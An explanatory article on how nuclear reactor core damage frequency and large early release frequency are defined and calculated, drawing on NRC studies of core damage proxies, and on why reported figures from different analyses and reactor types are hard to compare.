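# Core damage and large early release: how they are defined and whether reported frequencies can be compared

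## What the two frequencies count and why they are compared

Core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) summarise the accident risk of a nuclear power reactor. CDF is the estimated number of core damage events per reactor-year (one reactor over one year). Core damage means overheating of the fuel that is severe and widespread enough to threaten a significant release of radioactive material from the fuel, though the exact wording varies. LERF is the estimated frequency of large releases to the environment that happen before evacuation or other measures can effectively protect people nearby. A third measure, large release frequency (LRF), includes large releases whenever they occur.

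Severe accidents are too rare to estimate these frequencies by counting events at a single plant. Analysts instead use a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), a model that lists accident sequences at a plant and estimates their frequencies. In the United States it is called a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a question-and-answer report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), collected estimates from American operators. CDFs for 61 reactors ranged from about 4×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (10⁻⁴ is one in ten thousand, 10⁻⁶ one in a million), and LERFs for 55 reactors ranged from about 8×10⁻⁸ to 3×10⁻⁵. The highest CDF is about 25 times the lowest, and the highest LERF is nearly 400 times the lowest. Some of that spread comes from real differences between plants and some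 from how each analyst built the model.

### From lost cooling to a release

In most power reactors the fuel is uranium dioxide, pressed into pellets and stacked inside long, thin metal tubes called cladding. According to NRC's *Full-Text Glossary*, cladding keeps the coolant from corroding the fuel and keeps fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, out of the coolant. The coolant, usually ordinary water, flows past the tubes and carries the heat away. In a boiling-water reactor the water boils in the core and the steam drives a turbine. In a pressurised-water reactor the water stays liquid under high pressure and heats a second water circuit through the thin tubes of a steam generator.

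A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products go on decaying. It gives off around 6 per cent of its full power in the first seconds after shutdown and still roughly half a per cent a day later, which is some 15 megawatts for a core of 3,000 thermal megawatts. The core therefore needs a continuous supply of cooling water. If the pumps stop and nothing replaces them, the water boils away, its level sinks below the top of the fuel, and the exposed cladding heats up. Hot zirconium, the usual cladding metal, reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen and more heat. The cladding tubes burst and release the gases that had collected inside them. With further heating the fuel melts, slumps to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel and may penetrate it.

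Core damage is an early stage on this path and core melt a later one, although people often treat the terms as synonyms. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered, and large amounts of it moved roughly 80 minutes after that. In computer reconstructions of the 2011 Fukushima Dai-ichi accidents, one to two hours passed between the first damage and the first movement of fuel. An analyst who accounts for the chance that operators restore water during such an interval will count fewer melts than one who does not.

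The containment is a gas-tight structure of steel or reinforced concrete between the reactor vessel and the outside world. Designers size it for the pressures and temperatures of the accidents they plan for, with safety margins that lead engineers to expect it to hold well beyond them. NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* describes several ways in which radioactive material can still get out. The structure can break under pressure, valves on the pipes through its wall can fail to close, or operators may open a vent on purpose to prevent an uncontrolled rupture. The material may also bypass the containment. If a steam generator tube breaks, water from the damaged core can leak into the second circuit, whose relief valves discharge outside the containment.

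### Three levels of analysis and two stand-ins for harm

A Level 1 PSA starts from an initiating event, a disturbance such as a broken pipe or a lost grid connection, and follows the successes and failures of equipment and operators until the core is either safe or damaged. Its main result is CDF. A Level 2 PSA analyses whether the containment holds in the core damage sequences and, if it does not, how much radioactive material escapes and when. Analysts then group sequences with similar release size and timing into release categories. LERF is the summed frequency of the categories that count as large and early, and LRF is the summed frequency of those that count as large. A Level 3 PSA follows the release off site and estimates radiation doses, deaths, cancers, contaminated land and sometimes economic cost.

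Few studies go as far as a Level 3 probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, has current guides for the first two levels, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) and *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025). It proposed a Level 3 guide in its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025). France's reviewers replied, in comments collected in the IAEA's *DS560 Draft DPP for the Safety Guide* (2025), that no IAEA standard requires a Level 3 PSA and that it is not common practice.

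Regulators want to limit harm to people, but only Level 3 estimates it, so they use CDF and LERF as stand-ins. Under NRC's 1986 safety goals, nuclear accidents or operation should add very little to the risk that people living near a plant already face from other causes. The goals cover two harms, prompt death from acute radiation and later death from cancer. NRC uses LERF as the stand-in for prompt deaths and CDF for cancer deaths because both are easier to compute than the harm itself. A prompt death takes a high dose in a short time, which people are likely to receive only if a lot of radioactive material reaches them before they leave. Cancers can follow from smaller doses spread over years, so a slow release matters too.

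CDF and LERF are only rough stand-ins for the risk to people near a plant. A core damage event adds to CDF even if the containment holds and almost nobody outside is harmed. NRC notes that a release judged large by its health effects at one site need not count as large at another, because population and weather differ. Two plants with identical LERFs can therefore pose quite different risks to their neighbours.

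### The arithmetic behind a reported frequency

For each accident sequence *i*, let *f* be the frequency of the initiating event and *p* the probability that protection then fails, so that the core is damaged. CDF is the sum over all sequences:

CDF = Σᵢ fᵢ × pᵢ

Let *q* be the probability that core damage reached by that sequence leads to a large early release. Then:

LERF = Σᵢ (fᵢ × pᵢ) × qᵢ

Only *f* has a unit, events per reactor-year, and the other two are plain probabilities, so both sums come out per reactor-year.

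An imaginary pressurised-water reactor has only two accident sequences, and all the numbers below are invented. In sequence A, the plant loses grid power and both emergency diesel generators fail. In sequence B, a steam generator tube breaks and the operators and safety systems fail to keep the core covered.

| Invented example | A: loss of grid power | B: steam generator tube rupture | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
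| Initiating events per reactor-year (f) | 5×10⁻² | 2×10⁻³ | |
| Probability that protection fails (p) | 4×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻³ | |
| Core damage events per reactor-year (f × p) | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁶ | **CDF = 2.2×10⁻⁵** |
| Probability of a large early release after core damage (q) | 0.01 | 0.5 | |
| Large early releases per reactor-year (f × p × q) | 2×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁶ | **LERF = 1.2×10⁻⁶** |

Sequence A accounts for about nine-tenths of the CDF, and sequence B for more than four-fifths of the LERF. Sequence B is rare, but it dominates the LERF because the broken tube lets radioactive material bypass the containment. Adding a third diesel generator would cut the CDF sharply but barely change the LERF.

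Most of the work goes into estimating *p*, which depends on how failures combine and on the success criterion, the minimum equipment and operator action that will prevent core damage in the model. Analysts look for minimal cutsets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to damage the core. Loss of the grid plus failure of both diesel generators is one such combination. Adding a broken electric pump to it changes nothing, because the pump already has no power.

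Suppose each generator in the example fails to start 2 times in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 4×10⁻⁴, the figure in the table. But both may run on the same batch of bad fuel oil. If the analyst adds a shared cause like this with probability 1×10⁻³, *p* for sequence A rises to 1.4×10⁻³. Although the plant has not changed, CDF more than triples to 7.2×10⁻⁵, and LERF rises by only about 40 per cent, to 1.7×10⁻⁶.

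### Reactor-years

A hundred reactors running for one year accumulate a hundred reactor-years, as do ten reactors running for ten years. Analysts can use this unit to extend an estimate for one plant to a whole fleet. Siu and colleagues took the average American CDF of about 5×10⁻⁵, multiplied it by roughly 100 reactors, and got about 5×10⁻³ core damage events a year for the whole country, or a 5 per cent chance of core damage over ten years if the plants don't change.

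A CDF of 10⁻⁴ per year can be used to work out the chance of core damage over a real period, such as about 0.4 per cent over 40 years. The corresponding average interval of 10,000 years is theoretical, because no plant lasts that long.

Some studies give frequencies per year of reactor operation and others per calendar year. If a study gives 2.0×10⁻⁵ per year at power and the reactor is at power 90 per cent of the time, the same accidents amount to 1.8×10⁻⁵ per calendar year, before accidents during shutdown are added. The difference is small next to the other uncertainties, and Siu and colleagues ignore it in their rough estimates, but it matters when comparing two close figures.

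### Becquerels, caesium-137 and iodine-131

The becquerel is a unit of radioactivity equal to one atomic decay per second. Accident releases are so large that analysts use the terabecquerel (TBq), which is a trillion becquerels.

A damaged core can release many radioactive substances. An NRC study of five American plants, published in 1990, tracked 60 of them in nine groups of elements that behave alike. To state the size of a release in one or two figures, regulators mostly use iodine-131 and caesium-137. Both escape easily from overheated fuel and travel far on the wind. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its activity every eight days, so it matters most in the first weeks. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, settles on soil and buildings, and largely determines how long people have to stay away.

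Siu and colleagues give estimated releases for the three best-known accidents. Chernobyl, in 1986, released about 1.2 million TBq of iodine-131 and 85,000 TBq of caesium-137. Fukushima released about 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 11,000 TBq of caesium-137. At Three Mile Island, much of the core melted, but the containment limited the iodine-131 release to about 0.55 TBq.

The choice of isotope affects how large an accident looks. Fukushima's iodine figure is about twelve times its caesium figure, but after 80 days, or ten iodine half-lives, decay had reduced the iodine to about 130 TBq, while the caesium had hardly changed. Two release frequencies are therefore not directly comparable if one analyst defined a "large" release by its iodine and the other by its caesium.

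### Who compares the numbers

Regulators often compare a plant with itself. When an operator asks to change its licence, for example to keep a safety pump out of service longer during repairs, NRC considers ΔCDF, the CDF after the change minus the CDF before it. Both figures come from the same model, and Siu and colleagues point out that many of its uncertainties affect the difference less than they affect either figure alone. After an incident, NRC staff also estimate how probable core damage was, given what had already gone wrong, and use this estimate along with other factors to decide what kind of inspection team to send.

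Operators use their own PSAs to judge the risk of a maintenance job before starting it and, when they apply to renew a licence, to look for improvements worth the money. Vendors must describe a PSA and its results when they ask NRC to certify a new design. The CDFs for new designs run from about 4×10⁻⁸ to 2×10⁻⁶, lower than the CDF of any of the 61 operating reactors. Siu and colleagues credit lessons from earlier PSAs for these low values. They also advise comparing only estimates from PSAs of the same scope, which matters to a buyer weighing a new design against an old plant.

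Members of the public and outside researchers tend to compare the models' estimates with the accident record. After Fukushima, several authors did this by dividing the number of accidents worldwide by total reactor-years. During the review of a licence extension for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a commenter argued that the plant's analysis was inadequate because it had not estimated CDF from direct experience. NRC staff disagreed, saying that a worldwide average ignores differences in design, procedures and regulation.

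Comparisons between plants need more checks when the plants do not share a model. The first check is which proxy each analysis uses for core damage, meaning a calculable condition such as a water level or a limit on cladding temperature. For release frequencies, the reader then has to find out what "large" and "early" mean, both in American practice and in countries that set thresholds in becquerels. The next check is scope, which NRC defines by five factors: the radiation sources included, the people exposed, the plant's operating states, the hazards that can start an accident, and the level of the analysis. The reader also has to check the units. Once definitions, scope and units match, any remaining difference may come from the plants or from the models, and it takes some work to tell which. The last check is against the accident record, and it is the only one that does not depend on a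 PSA.

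## Checking what counts as core damage

Two CDFs are comparable only if the analysts counted the same kind of event as core damage. American documents now define core damage in broadly similar words, but the definitions have changed over the decades and are too loose to use in a calculation. Analysts therefore have to add a proxy, and in some accidents the choice of proxy determines whether the core counts as damaged.

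### From "core melt" to "core damage"

In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who review reactor safety for NRC, proposed a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the figure stayed in use while the event it applied to changed. In May 1987 the committee repeated the goal for "core melt", which it defined as "loss of assured core cooling which can result in severe core damage", so an accident could count as core melt without any melting. The committee noted several later stages at which operators could still stop the accident before it threatened the containment. In 1990 the Commission, which heads NRC, endorsed a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation as a useful benchmark for accident prevention.

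Some damaged cores never melt, so a core melt frequency from the early 1980s and a core damage frequency from today may not count the same accidents, even when both are compared with the same 10⁻⁴ benchmark.

The definition also affects the share of accidents that go on to a large release, which the committee wanted to be less than one in ten. An analyst who counts damage at an earlier stage adds sequences in which operators restore water before much damage occurs. CDF rises and the share that end in a large release falls, although the plant releases radioactive material as often as before. A high CDF with a very low share may therefore only reflect a broad definition of core damage.

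NRC's public glossary now describes CDF as the likelihood that an accident could damage the fuel, without specifying how much fuel must be damaged or how badly. The standard for American PSAs, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), defines core damage more fully. The core must lose its water cover and heat up until analysts expect prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage. The damage must also involve enough of the core to harm public health if the radioactive material escaped. In the December 2020 revision of its Regulatory Guide 1.200, NRC endorsed the 2009 version of the standard with clarifications. ASME and ANS published a new edition in 2022, so it helps to note which edition an operator followed.

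The 2009 version includes examples of proxies that analysts have used. For a boiling-water reactor they are a water level below one-third of the core's height or a peak core temperature above 2,500 °F. For a pressurised-water reactor there are more:

- water below the top of the fuel for a prolonged period;
- a peak temperature above 2,200 °F, if the computer code models the core in detail;
- a peak temperature above 1,800 °F, if the code models the core simply, for instance as a single block;
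- steam leaving the core at more than 1,200 °F for 30 minutes, again with a simple code.

These are examples, and an analyst may justify others. Two PSAs can therefore both meet the standard and place the start of core damage at different points in the same accident. NRC staff hoped their glossary of risk terms would help people tell disagreements over words from technical ones. A disagreement about whether a given sequence "damages the core" can easily be over words.

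### Why a definition needs a proxy

A PSA can contain tens of thousands of combinations of failures, and each must be classified as either safe or core damage. Analysts cannot simulate the physics of every combination. According to NRC's *Compendium of Analyses to Investigate Select Level 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), they run a physics code on selected accidents and use the results to set success criteria for the rest.

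The code calculates water levels, temperatures and masses of hydrogen, minute by minute, but not "severe fuel damage" itself. The analyst therefore picks one of these quantities as a proxy, sets a limit, and treats any run that crosses the limit as core damage. This choice affects how much equipment the model counts as enough to prevent core damage and how long operators have to act.

Different choices have produced inconsistent PSAs. NRC keeps its own risk models of American plants and took most of their success criteria from the operators' PSAs. Some operators had based these criteria on deliberately pessimistic licensing calculations and others on realistic ones. NRC found that, as a result, some plants that should behave alike in an accident had different success criteria for it.

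A temperature proxy also leaves out part of the definition. ASME and ANS require damage to a substantial part of the core, but peak cladding temperature describes only the hottest spot. The proxy works when the whole core is drying out, because the rest of the fuel then heats up soon after the hottest rod. It would work badly for an accident that blocked coolant flow to a few fuel assemblies and left the others cool.

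### The origin of 2,200 °F and 17 per cent

Both limits come from section 50.46 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations, the rule on emergency core cooling. An operator must show by calculation that, after a pipe break, the emergency system keeps the cladding below 2,200 °F (1,478 K, or about 1,200 °C). Oxidation may use up no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness. The reaction with steam may produce no more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

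The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted these limits in 1973 after a long public hearing. It was concerned that hot cladding, which absorbs oxygen from steam, could become brittle enough to shatter when cold emergency water reached it. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had oxidised pieces of cladding in steam, cut them into rings and squeezed them. Rings that stayed within roughly 2,200 °F and 17 per cent oxidation kept some ability to bend, while those oxidised at higher temperatures were more likely to crack. Oxidation also speeds up as the metal gets hotter, which was another reason to stay well below the temperature at which the heating sustains itself.

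Engineers trust the core to stay coolable within the rule's limits, and PSA analysts adopted the 2,200 °F limit as a proxy for the start of core damage. Fuel rods can begin to leak at lower temperatures. In NRC's runs, gases escaped from the rods once the cladding reached 1,173 K (about 1,650 °F). Unoxidised cladding melts and starts to dissolve the fuel at about 2,030 K, some 550 K above the proxy, according to *Application of Uncertainty Analyses with the MAAP4 Code* by Nagashima, Alammar and colleagues.

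Licensing analysts often use pessimistic inputs and consider a large pipe break, which uncovers the core within moments, while PSA analysts use realistic inputs and mostly study smaller leaks and equipment failures that develop over hours. NRC warns readers not to treat its runs as tests of compliance, and notes that the runs crossed the 50.46 limits in a different order than licensing calculations usually do.

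### Thirteen proxies in four accidents

NRC and its contractor, Energy Research, Inc., used MELCOR, a severe accident code that Sandia National Laboratories developed for NRC, to compare 13 proxies for core damage. They took two water levels from older PSAs, the top of the fuel for pressurised-water reactors and one-third of fuel height for boiling-water reactors, and added a level at two-thirds of fuel height. Three more proxies came from the 50.46 limits. One was a steam temperature of 1,200 °F at the core exit, which some plants use as a signal for operators to switch to their severe accident guidelines. Another was the release of 3 per cent of the caesium in the fuel, which matches an NRC estimate of how much sits in the gap between pellets and cladding and escapes when a rod bursts. The remaining proxies were the first escape of noble gases and several other cladding temperatures, including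 2,876 °F, where oxidation shifts to a faster rate.

The analysts applied all 13 to four accidents at three plants:

- At Byron in Illinois, a pressurised-water reactor, an electrical fault at full power shuts off the normal water supply to the steam generators, and the backup supply fails. After 20 minutes the operators open a relief valve and inject water with one pump. Pressure later climbs so high that the pump cannot push water in.
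- Also at Byron, a pipe outside the containment breaks a day after shutdown and leaks about 63 litres a second. The reactor system is still closed and hot.
- At Surry in Virginia, also a pressurised-water reactor, a steam generator tube breaks. Pumps keep the core covered until their water tank runs dry, and nobody refills it.
- At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling-water reactor, all AC power fails. A steam-driven pump keeps the core covered until the batteries that control it run out after eight hours.

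The base run for each accident crossed every proxy, at the times below.

| Proxy (times in hours after the accident starts) | Byron, at power | Byron, shut down | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water below top of fuel | 1.35 | 0.75 | 34.67 | 9.60 |
| Water below two-thirds of fuel height | 1.47 | 0.79 | 36.47 | 9.97 |
| Water below one-third of fuel height | 1.58 | 3.12 | 37.00 | 10.38 |
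| Cladding above 1,200 °F | 1.66 | 2.87 | 37.17 | 10.36 |
| Core-exit temperature above 1,200 °F | 1.68 | 2.93 | 37.40 | 10.44 |
| First noble gas release from fuel | 1.81 | 3.16 | 37.57 | 10.69 |
| Hydrogen above 1% of maximum | 1.88 | 3.32 | 37.63 | 10.83 |
| Caesium release above 3% | 1.81 | 3.16 | 37.63 | 11.14 |
| Cladding above 2,200 °F | 1.91 | 3.34 | 37.90 | 10.99 |
| Oxide above 17% of cladding | 1.94 | 3.55 | 37.90 | 11.07 |
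| Cladding above 2,500 °F | 1.92 | 3.37 | 38.07 | 11.05 |
| Cladding above 2,876 °F | 1.93 | 3.39 | 38.13 | 11.09 |
| Cladding above 3,000 °F | 1.94 | 3.40 | 38.15 | 11.10 |
| **Gap between first and last proxy** | **0.59** | **2.80** | **3.48** | **1.54** |

Most of each gap is between the proxies based on water level and those based on high cladding temperature. Cladding that reached 2,200 °F took only another 2 to 15 minutes to reach 3,000 °F, so an analyst who uses 2,500 °F will nearly always agree with one who uses 2,200 °F. Analysts disagree when one uses the water level at the top of the fuel and the other uses a temperature. In the Byron shutdown accident, these two criteria were met more than two and a half hours apart, because the water took over two hours to fall from two-thirds of the fuel height to one-third.

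For accidents at power, NRC recommended a cladding temperature of 2,200 °F as the proxy for core damage in MELCOR calculations, because it was neither too cautious nor too lenient. No single water level is equivalent to that temperature. On average over the four simulated accidents, 86 per cent of the core was above the water when the cladding reached 2,200 °F, but the figure ranged from 75 to 100 per cent. At Surry, the water had already dropped about 8 centimetres below the bottom of the fuel.

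For shutdown, the analysts doubted that one proxy was enough and suggested combining a water level of one-third of fuel height, a cladding temperature above 2,200 °F and a caesium release above 3 per cent. If only one is used, they treated the water level as a warning of fuel damage and the temperature as a warning of more serious damage. They called the shutdown work a first attempt, and it covered one plant with its reactor vessel still closed.

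The time of core damage depended much less on the choice of proxy than on the assumptions about the accident. At Peach Bottom, the 2,200 °F proxy was reached at 4.27 hours if the batteries lasted two hours, and at 18.57 hours if the pump kept running without battery control. In the base run, the earliest and latest proxies were only 1.54 hours apart. At Surry, core damage came at 7.77 hours when a half-size tube break led to a relief valve sticking open, compared with 37.90 hours in the base run.

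The three plant models used the same criterion, "water below the top of the fuel", but calculated it in three different ways. For Byron, the analysts used the collapsed level, which is the height the water would have without steam bubbles, in one ring of the core. For Surry, they used the swollen level, which includes the bubbles, and took the lowest of five rings. For Peach Bottom, they used the swollen level in the middle ring. Bubbles raise the level of boiling water, so the collapsed level falls below the top of the fuel sooner.

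The caesium proxy has a similar problem. The Byron model placed more than 3 per cent of the caesium in the gap, so it crossed the limit as soon as the first rod released its gas. The other two models placed less than 3 per cent there, and at Peach Bottom the caesium proxy was the last of the 13 to be reached. The oxidation proxy for Byron and Peach Bottom included metal from the cladding, guide tubes and other parts, but a check for the at-power accident at Byron found that including the extra metal changed the time by less than a minute.

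### Runs in which the proxy decides the outcome

All four base runs ended in core damage under every proxy, and the choice of proxy changed only the timing. NRC also varied one assumption at a time in each accident, and some of those runs counted as core damage under one proxy but not another.

In two of the nine runs of the at-power accident at Byron, the water fell below one-third of fuel height but the fuel never reached 2,200 °F. An analyst who used that water level as a proxy would count both runs as core damage. In one, the reactor shut down 11 seconds into the accident, sooner than in the base run, and the cladding temperature peaked at 1,123 K (about 1,560 °F). In the other, the analysts reduced decay heat to 80 per cent of its normal value, and the cladding stayed below 964 K (about 1,280 °F). MELCOR calculated no release of gas from the rods in either run.

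Fourteen runs covered the shutdown accident. In four of them, operators started emergency injection within the first hour or so. The water still dropped below two-thirds of the fuel height, but it stayed above one-third and the cladding did not even reach 1,200 °F.

| Runs that count as core damage | Byron at power (9 runs) | Byron shut down (14 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Water below top of fuel | 9 | 14 |
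| Water below two-thirds of fuel height | 9 | 14 |
| Water below one-third of fuel height | 9 | 10 |
| Cladding above 2,200 °F | 7 | 10 |

The two-sevenths share of undamaged runs doesn't show how much the water-level proxy raises Byron's CDF, because the analysts chose the runs to see which assumptions matter, and the runs are not equally likely. If the two undamaged at-power runs represent 1 per cent of the times this accident happens, the proxy overstates the accident's core damage frequency by about 1 per cent. If they represent half, it doubles the frequency. The proxy changed no outcome at the other two plants. All 11 Peach Bottom runs crossed every proxy, and the one Surry run that avoided damage crossed none in 72 hours.

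In a separate set of 100 runs, the analysts modeled an accident at Byron in which all feedwater fails, drawing the inputs from probability distributions. The inputs included the reactor's power when the accident began, the time the backup feedwater failed, how fast the operators reacted and how much water the pump delivered. Because each run carries equal weight, the share that ends in damage estimates the probability of damage given the accident. The cladding passed 2,200 °F in 57 runs with one relief valve available and in 15 with two.

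In six of the undamaged two-valve runs, the cladding temperature peaked between 890 and 1,042 K. The surrounding water could not have been nearly that hot, so part of the fuel must have been in steam. Counting any exposure of the fuel as core damage would have given at least 21 damaged runs instead of 15, and so a probability at least 40 per cent higher. This result covers only one accident in one plant model, and 21 is a lower limit because fuel can be exposed briefly without heating up much.

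### How an earlier proxy raises CDF

Even when a simulation run crosses every proxy for core damage, using one that is crossed earlier raises the calculated CDF because it leaves operators less time to act. Sequences such as a station blackout often end when somebody restores power or restarts a pump. The PSA includes the probability that this does not happen before the chosen proxy is crossed.

The Peach Bottom base run shows the size of the effect. The water drops below the top of the fuel at 9.60 hours and the cladding reaches 2,200 °F at 10.99 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the time needed to restore cooling follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 hours. The probability that operators have not restored it by time *t* is then:

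P(t) = exp(−t / 5)

At 9.60 hours this gives 0.147, and at 10.99 hours 0.111. The sequence's frequency is proportional to this probability, so using the water-level proxy makes it 1.32 times as high. With this distribution, the ratio depends only on the 1.39 hours between the two deadlines, not on how long the core was covered before.

The earlier proxy doubles the sequence's frequency if the assumed mean recovery time is 2 hours, but adds about 15 per cent if it is 10 hours. A real PSA would use recovery data for the local grid and the plant's equipment. The effect on total CDF is smaller. If the blackout sequence accounts for a fifth of the plant's CDF, a 32 per cent rise in that sequence adds about 6 per cent to the total.

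The calculation assumes that cooling restored just before the deadline is in time. NRC tested this in six blackout cases at Peach Bottom and Byron by restoring cooling later and later until the cladding passed 2,200 °F despite it. In five of the cases, resuming water injection five to seven minutes before the cladding would otherwise have passed that temperature was enough. Setting the later deadline at Peach Bottom five minutes earlier reduces the 32 per cent to about 30 per cent.

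The sixth case was a blackout during shutdown at Byron, in which operators restored a pump that only circulates water already in the system. They had to restore it 119 minutes before core damage, because the analysis assumed that a relief valve would stick open after opening and closing hundreds of times. The system would then lose its water, leaving the pump nothing to circulate. In such a case the stuck valve sets the deadline, so the choice between 2,200 °F and a somewhat earlier proxy makes no difference. All six times leave out the work of realigning valves and resetting controls.

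The exponential formula becomes unreliable for slow accidents. At Surry, the water reaches the top of the fuel 3.23 hours before the temperature reaches 2,200 °F. With the same 5-hour mean, using the earlier point as the proxy for core damage would nearly double the sequence's frequency. But the operators have more than 34 hours before the water reaches the top of the fuel, and the formula gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance that they fail for that long. After a day and a half, the reasons for failure probably have little to do with how quickly a typical crew works, so an analyst would need to model those reasons directly.

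### The same proxy in different codes

A temperature of 2,200 °F is calculated, so its meaning depends on the code. MELCOR divides the core into five rings and more than a dozen levels, and the peak is the temperature of the hottest cell. A code that treats the core as one block calculates a temperature closer to the core average, which is lower than the peak. ASME and ANS allow for this by giving 1,800 °F as an example limit for simple codes. A CDF calculated with a limit of 1,800 °F in a single-block code may be no more cautious than one calculated with 2,200 °F in MELCOR, so a reader comparing them needs to know both the limit and the code.

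The 100 sampled runs for Byron repeated an earlier study by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body. The earlier study used MAAP, the accident code that American companies use most. Each set of runs can be checked against three temperature limits.

| Damaged runs out of 100 | Above 1,800 °F | Above 2,200 °F | Above 2,600 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relief valve, MELCOR | 57 | 57 | 57 |
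| One relief valve, MAAP | 63 | 61 | 60 |
| Two relief valves, MELCOR | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Two relief valves, MAAP | 26 | 22 | 19 |

The NRC judged the agreement good for one valve and reasonable for two. The choice of temperature limit didn't affect the MELCOR results, because the cladding either stayed well below 1,800 °F or heated until the code no longer treated it as intact. Some MAAP runs peaked between these extremes, and with two valves, changing the limit changed the result from 19 to 26.

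The comparison is imperfect because the MAAP study modelled a generic plant with a different type of steam generator and a reactor that shut down at a different water level. The difference between 15 and 22 could also be partly chance, since each set had only 100 runs. When the analysts repeated the one-valve case with 50 runs, they got a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.57. Using a newer version of MELCOR changed the time of core damage in the other at-power accident at Byron from 1.91 to 1.92 hours.

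A code's inputs can affect its results more than the version used. Nagashima and colleagues checked MAAP4 against the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by changing the friction that slows steam as it circulates between the core and the space above it. With the usual values, the code calculated gas hot enough to melt all the structures just above the core, but inspectors found very little melting there. Much higher friction brought the calculation closer to the evidence and lowered the calculated peak temperature of those structures by about 220 °C, while the calculated amount of hydrogen hardly changed. A proxy based on the temperature of steam above the core is therefore likely to be more sensitive to this input than one based on hydrogen.

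Some analysts use no accident code at all. A spreadsheet that tracks only the water level cannot produce a cladding temperature, so a water-level proxy is the only one available. NRC tested a calculation of this kind for a blackout at Byron. It assumes that decay heat does nothing except boil water, and that the water receives heat only from the part of the fuel that it still covers. The water level then falls as:

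z(t) = H × exp(−E(t) / (M × h))

Here *z* is the height of water above the bottom of the fuel and *H* is the height of the fuel. *E* is the decay heat released since the water fell to the top of the fuel, *M* is the mass of water in the core at that moment, and *h* is the heat needed to boil one kilogram.

The water level never reaches zero in this formula, so anyone using it has to choose a level that represents core damage. The analysts first used the level at which the cladding reached 2,200 °F in a MELCOR run of the same blackout, with about 10 per cent of the core still covered. The formula gave 149 minutes, compared with 154 in MELCOR. They then used the level from their other Byron accident at power, with about 18 per cent covered, and got 141 minutes. The first result is close to MELCOR's partly because its key input came from MELCOR. For plants of similar design, a hand calculation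 still seems good enough to show whether two reported times to core damage are plausible. The same formula gave times within three minutes of Byron's for Callaway, Comanche Peak and Vogtle, three other plants of the same general type.

### Reactors that the definition fits badly

The 2,200 °F limit comes from a rule about uranium oxide pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes, cooled by ordinary water. NRC says its own results may partly apply to new large water-cooled reactors and to small ones with the steam generators inside the vessel, where the order in which the proxies are reached is more likely to hold than their timing. NRC does not expect the results to apply to reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant.

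Canadian-designed CANDU reactors use zirconium cladding and water but have a different core. The fuel lies in several hundred horizontal pressure tubes that run through a tank of cool heavy water, the moderator, which slows neutrons. If a channel loses its coolant and the emergency supply also fails, the fuel in it overheats. The hot pressure tube sags or swells against an outer tube, and heat passes through to the moderator. The fuel can be badly damaged while the channels stay in place.

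Canadian analysts reserve the term "severe core damage" for accidents in which the channels fail and the core loses its structure. An accident that an American analyst would count as core damage at 2,200 °F may fall into a lesser category of fuel damage in a Canadian study. Comparing a CANDU severe core damage frequency with an American CDF therefore favors the CANDU plant, by an amount that depends on how often the moderator keeps the channels from failing. A careful reader would add the frequencies of the lesser fuel damage categories to the CANDU figure before comparing.

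In high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, the fuel consists of particles less than a millimetre across, each coated with layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the fission products. The coolant is helium, so there is no water level to monitor, and there are no cladding tubes to burst. Tests have found that well-made particles keep nearly all their fission products up to about 1,600 °C, some 400 °C above the 2,200 °F limit used for water-cooled reactors. Applying that limit here would therefore count core damage while the fuel was still retaining them. Above about 1,600 °C the particles release material gradually, so even a better temperature limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

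Some molten salt reactors dissolve their fuel in the liquid that also serves as coolant, so the fuel is normally liquid and a "core melt frequency" has no meaning. Analysts worry instead about leaks of fuel salt, overheated drain tanks and the system that collects radioactive gas from the salt. Much of the radioactive inventory may be outside the core when an accident begins. Other designs use molten salt only to cool coated-particle fuel and are closer to gas-cooled reactors in this respect.

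NRC records that in 1990 the Commission directed staff to use the same subsidiary goals, such as one for core damage, for current and future plants within a design class. The goals could differ between classes, such as water-cooled, liquid-metal-cooled and gas-cooled reactors, but the large release guideline was to apply to all of them. Two designs from different classes could therefore both meet their core damage goals even though their core damage frequencies were not comparable.

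For advanced reactors, the American industry has developed a measure that doesn't depend on a definition of core damage. Analysts plot each accident sequence by its frequency and the radiation dose it would cause at the site boundary, then compare it with a target curve that allows higher doses only for rarer sequences. The method works for any fuel, but it needs estimates of the release and the dose, which many existing water-reactor PSAs don't contain.

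In October 2024, NRC proposed Part 53, a licensing rule for reactors of any type. Under the proposal, an applicant would choose one or more measures of the plant's overall risk, set an objective for each, and justify the measures and objectives to NRC, so CDF would not be required for every design. The final rule may differ. If it keeps this flexibility, two Part 53 applications could report different measures, and readers could not compare either with the CDF of an existing plant. They would have to compare release frequencies or off-site doses instead.

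## Checking what "large" and "early" mean in the United States

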